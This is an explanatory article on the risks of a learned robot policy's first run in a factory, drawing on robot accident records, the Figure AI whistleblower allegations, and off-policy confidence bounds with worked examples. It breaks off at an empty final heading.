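# The risk of running an untested reinforcement learning policy on a factory robot

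## Why the first run of a learned robot policy is a risk

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The learning program takes actions, gets a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Robotics engineers use it for jobs that are hard to program by hand, such as pushing an electrical connector into a socket with a few tenths of a millimetre of clearance. The trained controller is usually a neural network, and engineers cannot tell from inspecting its internal numbers how the robot will move. Someone in the factory therefore has to use other evidence to decide whether to let the robot move under the new controller for the first time.

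### The robot cell and its usual program

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists four main components of an industrial robot system in its technical manual: the arm, the control system, a handheld programming device called a teach pendant, and the end-effector, which is the tool at the end of the arm. A robot cell is this system together with the conveyors, worktables and clamps around it, and usually a fence or a sensor that detects people.

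To program the cell, a technician steers the arm with the teach pendant, at no more than 250 mm per second, and stores a series of positions, or waypoints. In production the arm replays them. Engineers at the robotics company Neuromeka, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, point out that such a robot makes little use of feedback from what its sensors perceive. That is a handicap, but it also makes the machine easy to judge. As OSHA's manual notes, the motion is predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. (Even then, a complex program may contain rare movements that catch workers by surprise.)

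Robots that follow fixed waypoints fail when parts vary. On Neuromeka's electric-motor line, flexible cables have to enter circuit-board holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance. The step had stayed manual because no two cables bend alike and the motors arrive in random positions. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in small-batch assembly, where hand-written programs are brittle and costly to adapt. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) ranks the alternatives, from fixed trajectories to programs that adjust to sensor readings, then controllers learned for one problem on one machine, and finally broadly pretrained models. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for a single assembly task belongs to the third group. It can cope with a bent cable, but a technician can no longer predict the next cycle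 from watching one.

### Policy, reward and return

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, trained a real robot arm to plug in connectors, and their set-up illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment. The controller receives only part of this information, through camera images and 18 numbers for the tool's position and velocity and the forces and torques on it. Ten times a second it outputs an *action*, six numbers that command a movement of up to 5 mm along each axis and 0.03 radians around it. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into the next action. After each action the training software computes a *reward*. The basic reward is 1 if an image classifier classifies the connector as fully seated and 0 if not, minus 0.01 for every step. An attempt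 ends at success or after 150 steps.

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the states, actions and rewards in one attempt. Its *return* is the total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and only the basic reward, an attempt that seats the connector on the 60th step has a return of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and one that runs out of time has a return of −1.50. Training raises the average return. When engineers report that a policy "scored well", they usually mean that this average, or the share of attempts that succeeded, was high.

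In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, typically by steering the robot by remote control, and the training software fits a policy to the demonstrations. This does not require a reward or trial and error. Imitation learning can be combined with reinforcement learning, as when Wang and colleagues gave their learner human demonstrations and corrected it during training. Many of the large pretrained robot models in the experiments below learned mainly by imitation. They are still relevant because any learned policy has a first run, but their failure rates are not estimates for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

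Where the training happens matters just as much. A collision in simulation damages nothing, so the learner can have thousands of them. The insertion policies in *InsertAnything* (2026) learned in simulation before moving to a physical robot, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on the physical robot. *SLAC* (2025) combines the two, with a first stage in simulation that penalises collisions, excessive force and large or abrupt actions, followed by further learning on real hardware. A policy trained on the robot makes its first physical run near the beginning of learning, when it performs worst, while a policy trained purely in simulation makes its first physical run after learning has finished.

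A policy also has a new first run each time the factory retrains it. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish execution, in which new observations change the robot's next action, from training, which changes the network's weights. They say new weights need validation before release. A factory that retrains its policy every month must therefore decide every month whether to run the new version.

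### Three kinds of loss

A bad policy on a factory robot can slow the line down, and at worst it can break the machine or injure someone nearby. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) describes this risk and proposes ways to use existing data to gain assurance about a policy's performance before anyone runs it.

An untested policy can slow production, damage equipment or product, and injure people, and some of these losses are harder to detect than others. Slower production shows up in every cycle as extra seconds and rejected parts, and a sensible reward will register it. Damage is more intermittent. A force sensor may catch a hard impact, but a hairline crack or a worn gearbox can go unnoticed for weeks. Injury requires a person within reach of the robot, so even many cycles in an empty cell provide very little evidence about what happens when a worker leans in to clear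 a jam.

People often use evidence about one kind of loss, such as failed tasks, to judge the risk of another, such as collisions. The simulated tests in *ROBOGATE* (2026) show how misleading this can be. Seven pretrained robot models attempted 68 industrial scenarios and completed none, while a conventional scripted controller completed them all. Although the seven models had the same success rate, one had no collisions and another had 66.

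A policy can also complete its task and still behave unsafely. In *SafeManip* (2026), between 29% and 42% of runs on a benchmark of simulated household tasks violated at least one safety property, depending on the policy, and some of those runs had reached their goal. Success was some evidence of safety, since failed runs handled each safety-relevant situation worse than successful ones, by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 7. But even successful runs had violations in 0.7% to 4.1% of such situations. Rates of that order would mean several violations per shift on a line that completes a thousand cycles a day.

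People can also mistake a good safety record for competence. A robot that hardly moves will rarely break anything, but its low number of violations doesn't show whether it can do the job.

### How a policy with good scores can do harm

A policy can score well and still do damage, most simply when its reward doesn't count the damage. Suppose a policy earns 0.40 for seating a connector on the 60th step, whether the plug slid in easily or the arm forced it in and bent a pin. Wang and colleagues saw a version of this, in which a policy keeps pushing against an edge while the force-sensitive controller beneath it yields. The insertion may succeed, but under a sustained load. They added two penalties to the reward, one for prolonged pushing and one for brief peaks in sideways force. Across four connector tasks, the average force peak in successful attempts was about 30% lower than with the comparison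 method, and the torque peak was 64% lower. The penalties discourage high force, but Wang and colleagues state that they impose no hard limit.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern "unsafe success". In one of its simulated tasks, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. The policy moves the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary goal check records a success. Luo and colleagues tested four pretrained policies and found that runs that reached their goal often broke a safety condition too. These results show that a goal check can miss many safety violations, but not how often this happens in a factory, because every task was built to contain a direct but unsafe route to the goal.

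The first run can also go wrong because the factory differs from the training conditions. If a policy learned to pick parts from a still tray and the parts now arrive on a conveyor, it may reach for where a part was half a second ago. In *LIBERO-Industry*, Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change in simulation. They took five policies already tuned on a standard benchmark and added moving belts, limited time windows and tight tolerances. Each policy failed all 360 of its attempts.

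A complete failure would be obvious within minutes. Smaller mismatches between training and the real robot are more worrying, because the policy may look competent until it meets one. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available reaching policy on a real arm. It behaved well from its usual starting pose, but when they started it from the manufacturer's default pose, the arm exceeded a joint limit and its hardware protection shut it down. The same group also ran a walking policy on a humanoid robot. Although the policy had been trained to respect position and torque limits, they counted 3.14 limit violations per second in simulation and 10.04 on the physical robot. The official model of the robot had its mass wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the group's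 corrections did not remove the whole error.

Third, the robot may still be exploring, which means trying actions to find out what they lead to. On the Neuromeka line, exploration repeatedly damaged the tips of the soldering iron and the cables, which is one reason Kim and colleagues chose imitation learning. In *CSO* (2026), refining policies for five tasks took 21.5 hours of robot time and 127 recoveries, about one every ten minutes, after the arm had reached the edge of its workspace or triggered a safety stop. Limiting force makes exploration gentler. Stranghöner and colleagues bound the contact forces while the robot learns, and *A Visual Reinforcement Learning-Based Separate Primitive Policy for Peg-in-Hole Tasks* (2025) sets a threshold of 15 newtons to keep the learner from developing aggressive habits. A factory can also eliminate this risk by freezing the policy before production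 starts, but freezing doesn't correct a bad reward or prepare the robot for an unfamiliar conveyor.

### What a confidence lower bound is

Hanna and colleagues argued that a high predicted return is not enough to justify running a policy, because a prediction from limited data can be badly wrong. They asked instead for a *confidence lower bound*, a number computed so that the probability of the true average return falling below it is at most a chosen value, such as 5%.

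Take 25 test insertions with an average return of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average is 0.20 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.04. A one-sided 95% bound lies about 1.71 standard errors below the average:

0.40 − 1.71 × 0.04 ≈ 0.33

The policy passes if the plant requires an average of at least 0.30, but not yet if it requires 0.35, even though the best estimate is 0.40. With 100 insertions and the same average and spread, the bound would rise to about 0.37, and the policy would meet the 0.35 requirement too. The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, that they took place under production conditions, and that their average follows roughly a bell curve.

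The 5% is the procedure's maximum error rate over many uses, not the chance that the bound for this particular robot is wrong. A company that computed 200 such bounds should expect up to ten to be too high. The bound also covers only what the return measures. If the reward ignores bent pins, a policy that bends a pin in every tenth connector gets the same 0.33 as a policy that bends none. To assess the risk of damage or injury, someone has to define a *harmful event* beforehand, such as contact with a person above a stated force, and bound how often it happens.

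The 25 insertions in the example, however, came from running the new policy, which the factory wants to avoid until it has the evidence. Hanna and colleagues therefore used trajectories recorded under a different policy, the *behaviour policy*, which was already controlling the robot, to estimate the return of the *candidate policy*, the one awaiting approval. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. How tight a bound it can give depends heavily on how similar the two policies are.

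Nearly ten years later, the same gap appears in the control of continuous industrial processes. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) argues that learned controllers are rare in safety-critical plants because operators lack deployment criteria with finite-sample guarantees, which hold for the amount of data an operator has. It proposes a test with three possible outcomes (deploy, abstain or reject) and a conventional controller as a fallback.

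### The task policy and the safety functions around it

Parts of the control system that are separate from the task policy can usually also stop the arm. These *safety functions* prevent harm by monitoring or limiting things like speed and position. They typically respond with a *protective stop*, a halt after which work can resume. According to OSHA's manual, the safety-related parts of a control system must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest.

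On the Neuromeka line, a laser scanner monitors two zones around the table. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when something enters the outer zone and stops when something enters the inner one, whatever the soldering policy is doing. However, the software that interprets the scanner's data is a neural network, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

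Safety functions change the kind of loss a bad policy causes. When Muraccioli and colleagues' arm passed its joint limit, the shutdown lost time and avoided a possible breakage. But a monitor designed to detect people will not detect a connector going in crooked, and a stop that comes too late will not prevent an injury. Any argument for allowing a first run therefore has to cover the policy and the safety functions separately.

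Evidence for such a case can come from accident records, bounds computed from logged data, simulation, counted physical trials, factories that already run learned controllers, and tests of the safety systems.

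## What accident records show about harm from robots

Accident records describe cases in which a robot has already hurt someone, and nearly all involve conventional robots that repeat a stored program. They are useful for learning how people end up in a robot's way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a learned policy would hit someone.

### Deaths and injuries in the official counts

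The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government investigations. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses this census to count deaths involving robots. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne, a researcher at the federal workplace safety institute NIOSH, searched the written descriptions of the deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". A manual review then removed cases in which the word appeared but no robot was involved.

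This left 41 deaths over 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. In 32 deaths (78%), though not necessarily the same 32, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the worker. Most of the robots (34) were stationary.

At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The true share may be higher, because a short description can leave out what the worker was doing. The descriptions specify the maintenance work in 17 of the 24 cases, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People were often within the robot's reach because something had already gone wrong with production. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the descriptions became more detailed, so the rise doesn't show that maintenance became more dangerous.

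The severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA are the best US source on serious but mostly nonfatal injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. A sensor that reliably detects a standing adult may still miss a hand, and Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need guards and collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities.

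*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and much larger count. Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 claims that matched the study's keywords, and 1,076 were kept. Most were minor, and 85% involved no more than seven days off work. The label "robot-related" is broad. About 58% of the claims came from contact with objects or equipment, but a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and another tenth from slips, trips and falls. Many of these strains and falls would have happened whatever control policy the robot was running.

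In Ohio, the median claim cost $532 but the average was $7,718, because six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the total cost. A factory that judged robot safety by the median claim would miss most of the harm. A policy's average return also hides serious accidents if they are rare.

Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed, which is plausible. But they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms and couldn't calculate injury rates, so the fall could also reflect changes in how many people worked near robots at the insured firms.

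### Three deaths and what the robot was doing

The counts show that robots hit people, but they usually don't show whether the robot moved incorrectly. A robot can kill someone while doing exactly what its program specifies. Three deaths between 1979 and September 2026 show how this can happen.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the first known robot death in the United States, which happened at a Ford plant in Michigan on January 25, 1979. The plant used robotic transfer vehicles to fetch parts from storage racks. The automated inventory system had a problem that day, so Robert Williams, 25, went to get parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a rack while the one-ton vehicles were still active, and the arm of one of them crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found his body. The inventory system's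 malfunction led Williams to enter the racks, but nothing in the account suggests that the arm itself departed from its normal motion.

The second death resembles a first run more closely, because the worker was checking whether a repair had worked. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary. On March 29, 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a cell with three robots to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment and stayed to watch. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee stepped into the area of one robot, which came down, hit the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, the fixture that holds parts in place, where a probe pierced the skull.

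The summary doesn't mention any abnormal movement, so the robot probably made the same descent as in the previous two cycles, this time with a person underneath. Those two successful cycles were reasonable evidence that the sensor now worked, but they couldn't show what would happen to someone in the robot's path, because nobody had been standing there.

The third death followed a test at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. Seol (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports that on September 21, 2026 staff were testing how a robotic machine stacked export goods on pallets. When the machine developed a fault, staff stopped it, dealt with the fault and told the workers to leave the area. One man, a contractor's employee in his forties, was still inside straightening the products on a pallet, and whoever restarted the machine did not notice him. The machine crushed his upper body. He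 had surgery for a fractured spine and died four days later.

Police and the labour ministry were still investigating when Seol's report appeared on September 28, so any finding about the cause is provisional. The initial fault may have been a real machine failure, but the fatal movement came after a deliberate restart. Nothing in the report suggests that the machine then did anything but resume its work, or that a learned policy was in control.

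A fourth case shows that a working safety function is not always enough. In 2015 a driverless forklift at a US water-bottling company detected an object in its path, sounded an alarm and stopped, as designed. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that the forklift would restart by itself once the object was gone, unless someone had pressed the emergency stop. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old worker bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view, to pull away a piece of plastic. With the plastic gone, the forklift restarted and the forks came down on him.

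All of these machines could have killed someone even with a perfect task policy. Replacing the stored program with a neural network would not have removed the hazard, since the network would still have had to lower the arm or the forks to do the job. It would have helped to have safety functions and a restart procedure that reliably kept the machine still while a person was within reach.

A learned policy could nevertheless make such accidents more likely by bringing people into the cell more often. The refinement runs in *CSO*, described earlier, needed a recovery about every ten minutes. If a factory worker had to step in for each one, a single shift would include dozens of entries and restarts, which is when people died in the cases above. A policy could therefore raise the risk of injury by getting stuck often, even if it never made a dangerous movement on its own.

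The other way is through lost predictability. With a learned policy, a spot that was safe for two cycles may not be safe in the third. (Knowing the path did not save the worker in 2018, so it would be a mistake to lean on this protection even with an ordinary robot.)

Layne cites an OSHA summary of Japanese and Swedish studies, which found that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming, when people have reasons to stand close to the robot and the usual routine doesn't apply. The first run of a new policy is a kind of testing, so it belongs in this group.

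### Incidents with humanoid robots

The conventional robots in these records mostly hurt people by moving as programmed. Reports about newer humanoid robots describe machines that moved in ways nobody intended, but the evidence for these reports is much weaker.

The most detailed allegations come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a US company that builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in northern California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

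Two of the allegations directly concern physical harm. The first, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025), is that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post with more detail from the filing, adds that the forces were over 20 times the human pain threshold. The second is that a malfunctioning robot punched a gash in a stainless-steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, gives the depth of the gash as a quarter of an inch. Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters of an inch and cites Futurism for the incident, but Futurism's article also gives a quarter, so the larger figure is probably an error.

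The blog post also describes a robot coming within two feet of kicking someone in the head. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's reading of the complaint, also lists claims that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety team's approval.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". When the coverage appeared in late November 2025, Figure had not yet filed a response to the complaint, and no court had tested either side's claims.

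Even if every allegation were true, the case would provide little evidence about learned policies. An impact test measures how hard the robot's body can hit, which depends on its motors, mass and speed limits. That force greatly affects how badly a mistake could injure someone, which is why engineers limit it, but the test doesn't measure how often a policy would make that mistake. The refrigerator incident is more relevant because it involves an unwanted movement, but none of these accounts establishes what caused it. Figure uses a learned system, Helix, which DDG describes as designed to learn from demonstrations. The punch could have come from Helix, a person steering the robot remotely, lower-level control software or a hardware fault, and the word "malfunction" could describe any of these.

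A September 2026 report from the Greek news site iefimerida.gr, *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία*, gives even less detail. It concerns an engineer in China who was testing a Unitree robot. According to the headline, the out-of-control robot kicked out and nearly hit the engineer in the face, but according to the photo caption, it did hit him. Neither identifies a cause. Unitree's robots can run learned walking policies, but that doesn't show that one was running here, or that it was at fault if it was.

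There appears to be no confirmed public case in which a reinforcement learning policy on an industrial robot injured someone. No public investigation appears to have traced serious equipment damage in a factory to such a policy either. Exploration on the Neuromeka line did cause minor damage to soldering tips and cables, but this was reported in the developers' own paper, and no accident database would have recorded it.

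### Why harm is hard to trace to a policy

The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring because current records mostly lack the detail needed to identify one. Layne had to search injury descriptions for keywords because the standard codes for the source of an injury don't separate robots from other machines. Surgical robots, for example, share a code with other medical equipment. The search could miss a description that mentions a "manipulator" but never a "robot", and Layne believes the count of 41 is probably too low. When Layne's paper came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering dedicated robot codes, which would solve this part of the problem.

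A robot code would still not show how the robot was controlled. The census leaves proprietary information, including brand names, out of its descriptions. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences, which were so sparse that in 55% of cases Suresh and colleagues could not determine whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not determine whether it had power. Descriptions this sparse are unlikely to show whether a neural network was choosing the robot's movements.

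Suresh and colleagues support adding the robot's model number to injury reports. This would help investigators find a defective arm, but it would help much less with learned control, because the same arm can switch between a waypoint program and a neural network within a day, and the network may change with every retraining. Investigators would also need the policy version.

They would also need a record of what happened just before the accident. If an arm swings into a clamp, the record should first show whether the commands came from the policy, a scripted recovery routine or a person with a remote control. Schoonover and colleagues describe a demolition machine that pinned its operator to a wall after he bumped the remote control against it. A witness who saw only the machine could easily have blamed its software.

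If the policy was in control, investigators can compare its commands with the movement of the joints. If the arm moved without a matching command, the likely cause is a fault in the motors, the joint sensors or the low-level controller. If the arm followed a bad command, investigators can check the policy's inputs next, since a camera knocked out of position can make a sound policy reach for the wrong place. The policy itself is the most likely cause only if the inputs were accurate and the command was still bad. Even then, the failure of a safety function to stop the arm may be a second cause.

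This requires synchronised logs of what the robot sensed, what the policy commanded and how the arm moved. A factory can record all of that on the first run, and has a strong reason to, because otherwise it can't tell a bad policy from a loose camera. If a plant has no such logs, an inspector investigating an injury there will probably just record "malfunction" again.

Near misses are another large gap, because all three US datasets record only events that led to a death, an injury or a claim. None of them would include a policy swinging the arm through a space where a worker stood ten seconds earlier, or a collision that breaks a gripper in an empty cell. Companies may log such events internally, but they rarely have a reason to publish them. If Gruendel is right that Figure had no formal system for tracking near misses, some companies may not keep such logs.

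### Why "no recorded deaths" does not mean "safe"

Learned policies have been moving real robots for years, and there is no known death from an AI-controlled factory robot. This is some evidence against the most extreme fears, because such a death would attract a lot of attention, and the weaknesses of the official codes would matter less. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such robots are running and how many people are near them.

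Neither number is available. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). That total covers all kinds of industrial robots and does not show how many run learned policies, so using it as the denominator for a claim about reinforcement learning would be badly misleading.

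Robots with learned policies are probably a very small fraction of the total, and publicity is a poor guide to how many there are. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" of the company's humanoids already at work. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had operated at the carmaker's South Carolina plant only during off-hours, practising picking up and placing parts. This account covers only early 2025, but it shows why hours of operation aren't enough to measure risk either, since few people were probably around for the robot to hurt.

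A rough calculation shows how little a record with no deaths can prove. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary industrial robots cause one death per 100,000 robot-years, where a robot-year is one robot in use for one year. Suppose also that 1,000 robots run learned policies for a year and that deaths occur independently. The probability of seeing no deaths is then e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of deaths.

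| How dangerous learned policies are | Expected deaths (λ) | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as ordinary robots | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 times as dangerous | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 times as dangerous | 1 | 37% |

A year without deaths would therefore be the expected result even if the learned policies were ten times as dangerous as ordinary programs. If they were a hundred times as dangerous, the chance of a year without deaths would still be more than one in three. The real numbers may differ a lot from these, but the conclusion holds for any fleet that is small compared with the number of robot-years per death.

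The missing denominator also limits what anyone can conclude about ordinary robots. Layne counted between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while worldwide installations rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but doesn't establish it, because the death counts cover only the United States and nobody recorded how many hours people spent within reach of the machines.

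Minor injuries and near misses would provide evidence faster than deaths. Only one of the 1,076 Ohio claims was for death benefits. A company that counts every unplanned contact, protective stop and entry into the cell could find a problem long before anyone dies, if it also records how many hours the policy ran and how many of those hours a person was within the robot's reach.

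## Guaranteed performance bounds from logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses the current policy's logs to estimate how a candidate policy would perform before it runs on the robot. Harm counts can't justify that first run because they build up only after the candidate starts running. The estimate works only if the current policy sometimes takes the actions that the candidate would take.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to use such logs to calculate a confidence lower bound on the candidate policy's average return. The method weights each logged return by how likely the candidate is to produce that trajectory, relative to the policy that generated the logs. It then averages the weighted returns and subtracts a margin for sampling error. This requires neither a simulator nor a trial of the candidate, but the margin can be very large.

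### Reweighting the logs

Suppose a robot inserts parts either fast or slowly, choosing at random. It inserts fast 20% of the time, and 70% of those attempts succeed. It inserts slowly the other 80% of the time, and 95% of those succeed, so the overall success rate is 90%. To increase output, the plant's engineers are considering a candidate policy that inserts fast 90% of the time. They need to know how many more insertions would fail.

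The plain average of the logs, 90%, is no answer, because most of the logged attempts were slow. Each attempt needs an importance weight:

w = [p(a₁|s₁) / q(a₁|s₁)] × [p(a₂|s₂) / q(a₂|s₂)] × … × [p(a_T|s_T) / q(a_T|s_T)]

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the candidate takes action a in state s, q(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and T is the number of actions in the trajectory. With one decision per attempt, a fast insertion has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a slow one has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If a success earns a return of 1 and a failure 0, then 1,000 logs in exactly the expected proportions give:

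| Logged action | Attempts | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 140 | 4.5 | 630 |
| Slow | 800 | 760 | 0.125 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | | 725 |

The estimate is 725/1,000, or 72.5%. That is also what the candidate would achieve: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 95% = 72.5%.

The two figures agree for a general reason. Write P(τ) for the probability of trajectory τ under the candidate, Q(τ) for its probability under the behaviour policy, and R(τ) for its return. The weight is P(τ)/Q(τ), so the expected weighted return is

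Σ Q(τ) × [P(τ)/Q(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P(τ) × R(τ)

and the right-hand side is the candidate's average return. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the parts, the motors and the surroundings respond to each action, but those factors are the same under both policies and cancel. This is why the method can do without a model of friction or contact forces.

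An unbiased estimate is right on average over many possible sets of logs, but the estimate from any single set can be far off. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives an extreme example from a small simulated grid world. One particular sequence of moves would make up about half of the candidate policy's trajectories, but the behaviour policy would produce it with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁷. That sequence accounted for more than half of the candidate's expected value. Because it never appeared in the logs, the estimate stayed far below the true value of about 0.97.

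### From an estimate to a lower bound

A concentration inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to fall from its true value. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. If X₁ to X_n are independent weighted returns, each between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true average ≥ observed average − b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For the insertion robot, b is 4.5, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. The margin is 4.5 × 0.0387, or about 17 percentage points, which puts the lower bound near 55%. If the plant requires 60%, the candidate fails, although its true success rate is 72.5%. With a thousand attempts by the candidate itself, b would be 1 and the lower bound would be about 69%. Much of the margin therefore comes from using another policy's data.

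If the robot instead makes three such decisions in a row, and a success requires all three insertions to succeed, the candidate's true success rate is 0.725³, or 38%. The largest weight is 4.5³, about 91, and the margin grows to 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is below −3, which is uninformative because a success rate can't be negative. The plant would need about 410,000 logs to bring the margin back to 17 percentage points.

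Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If no action is more than C times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the data needed for their importance weighting guarantee grows in proportion to C^H, where H is the number of steps. The connector policy of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, acts ten times a second for up to 150 steps. Even if C is only 1.1, the largest possible weight over 150 steps is about 1.6 million. To keep it under 3, no action could be more than about 0.7% likelier under the new policy than under the old one, and a new policy that similar would hardly be worth testing.

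The curse of horizon comes partly from importance weighting itself. Jiang and Xie describe a system with one state and two actions, whose logs come from choosing actions at random. A modest log is enough to learn what each action does. But a candidate policy that always takes the same action for 20 steps matches only about one logged trajectory in a million, and importance weighting gives all the others a weight of zero. Newer methods avoid this by learning a value function, which predicts the return from each state and action and lets them combine pieces of different trajectories. These methods assume that the state contains everything relevant and that the chosen family of functions can represent what they need to learn. The first assumption is doubtful on a robot, since a camera image doesn't show how stiff a cable is, for example. Importance weighting can work without that assumption.

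### How truncation tightens the bound

In the three-decision example, only about three of the 1,000 logs would show three successful fast insertions in a row, yet they would make up two-thirds of the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality also has to allow for the possibility of many more such logs.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh dealt with this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the true average, so a valid lower bound on the truncated average is also a valid lower bound on the original one. Large values no longer matter to the margin, which now depends on c:

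true average ≥ truncated average − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / n )

V is the sample variance of the truncated values. The formula adapts the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses both the observed spread of the data and the largest possible value. A truncation threshold that is too high leaves a wide margin, and one that is too low discards much of the return.

With 1,000 logs in the expected proportions, the untruncated version of this formula gives the three-decision task a lower bound of about −0.8. Truncating at 2.53 raises the bound to about 0.07, which is a real guarantee but a weak one for a policy that succeeds 38% of the time. Truncation does not improve the bound for the one-decision task, where the weight of 4.5 applies to a fifth of the logs and accounts for most of the estimate.

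An engineer must not choose the threshold c by trying values on the data used to compute the bound, because that would favour values that happened to look good. Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the trajectories for choosing c. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the rule against reusing the data and adds that returns that can be negative must first be shifted using a known minimum. With the basic connector reward, for example, returns run from −1.50 to 0.99, so an engineer would add 1.50 and divide by 2.49.

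The 2015 experiment compared four inequalities on mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers used a simplified version with 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the importance-weighted estimate was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion.

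| Inequality | What widens its margin | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| New truncated bound | The chosen threshold, here about 100 | 0.154 |
| Anderson | The largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The largest value possible, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | The largest value possible, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

All four bounds are valid, although two are too loose to be useful. Anderson's inequality gave the bound closest to the new one, but it requires all trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy, so it can't be used on a log that spans several versions of a robot's controller.

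A second test used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to real visitor data from a large company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement, up to 20 times per visitor. The candidate was better, with 0.086 expected clicks against 0.0765, but the truncated bound needed 2 million trajectories to establish any improvement with 95% confidence. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could collect that many in days or weeks. A production line that completes 1,000 cycles a day would need about five and a half years, and its trajectories would probably involve more than 20 decisions. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the method needs too much data for settings where data are scarce, such as robotics, and they turned to approximate bounds based on resampling and learned models.

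### Choosing a policy and testing it

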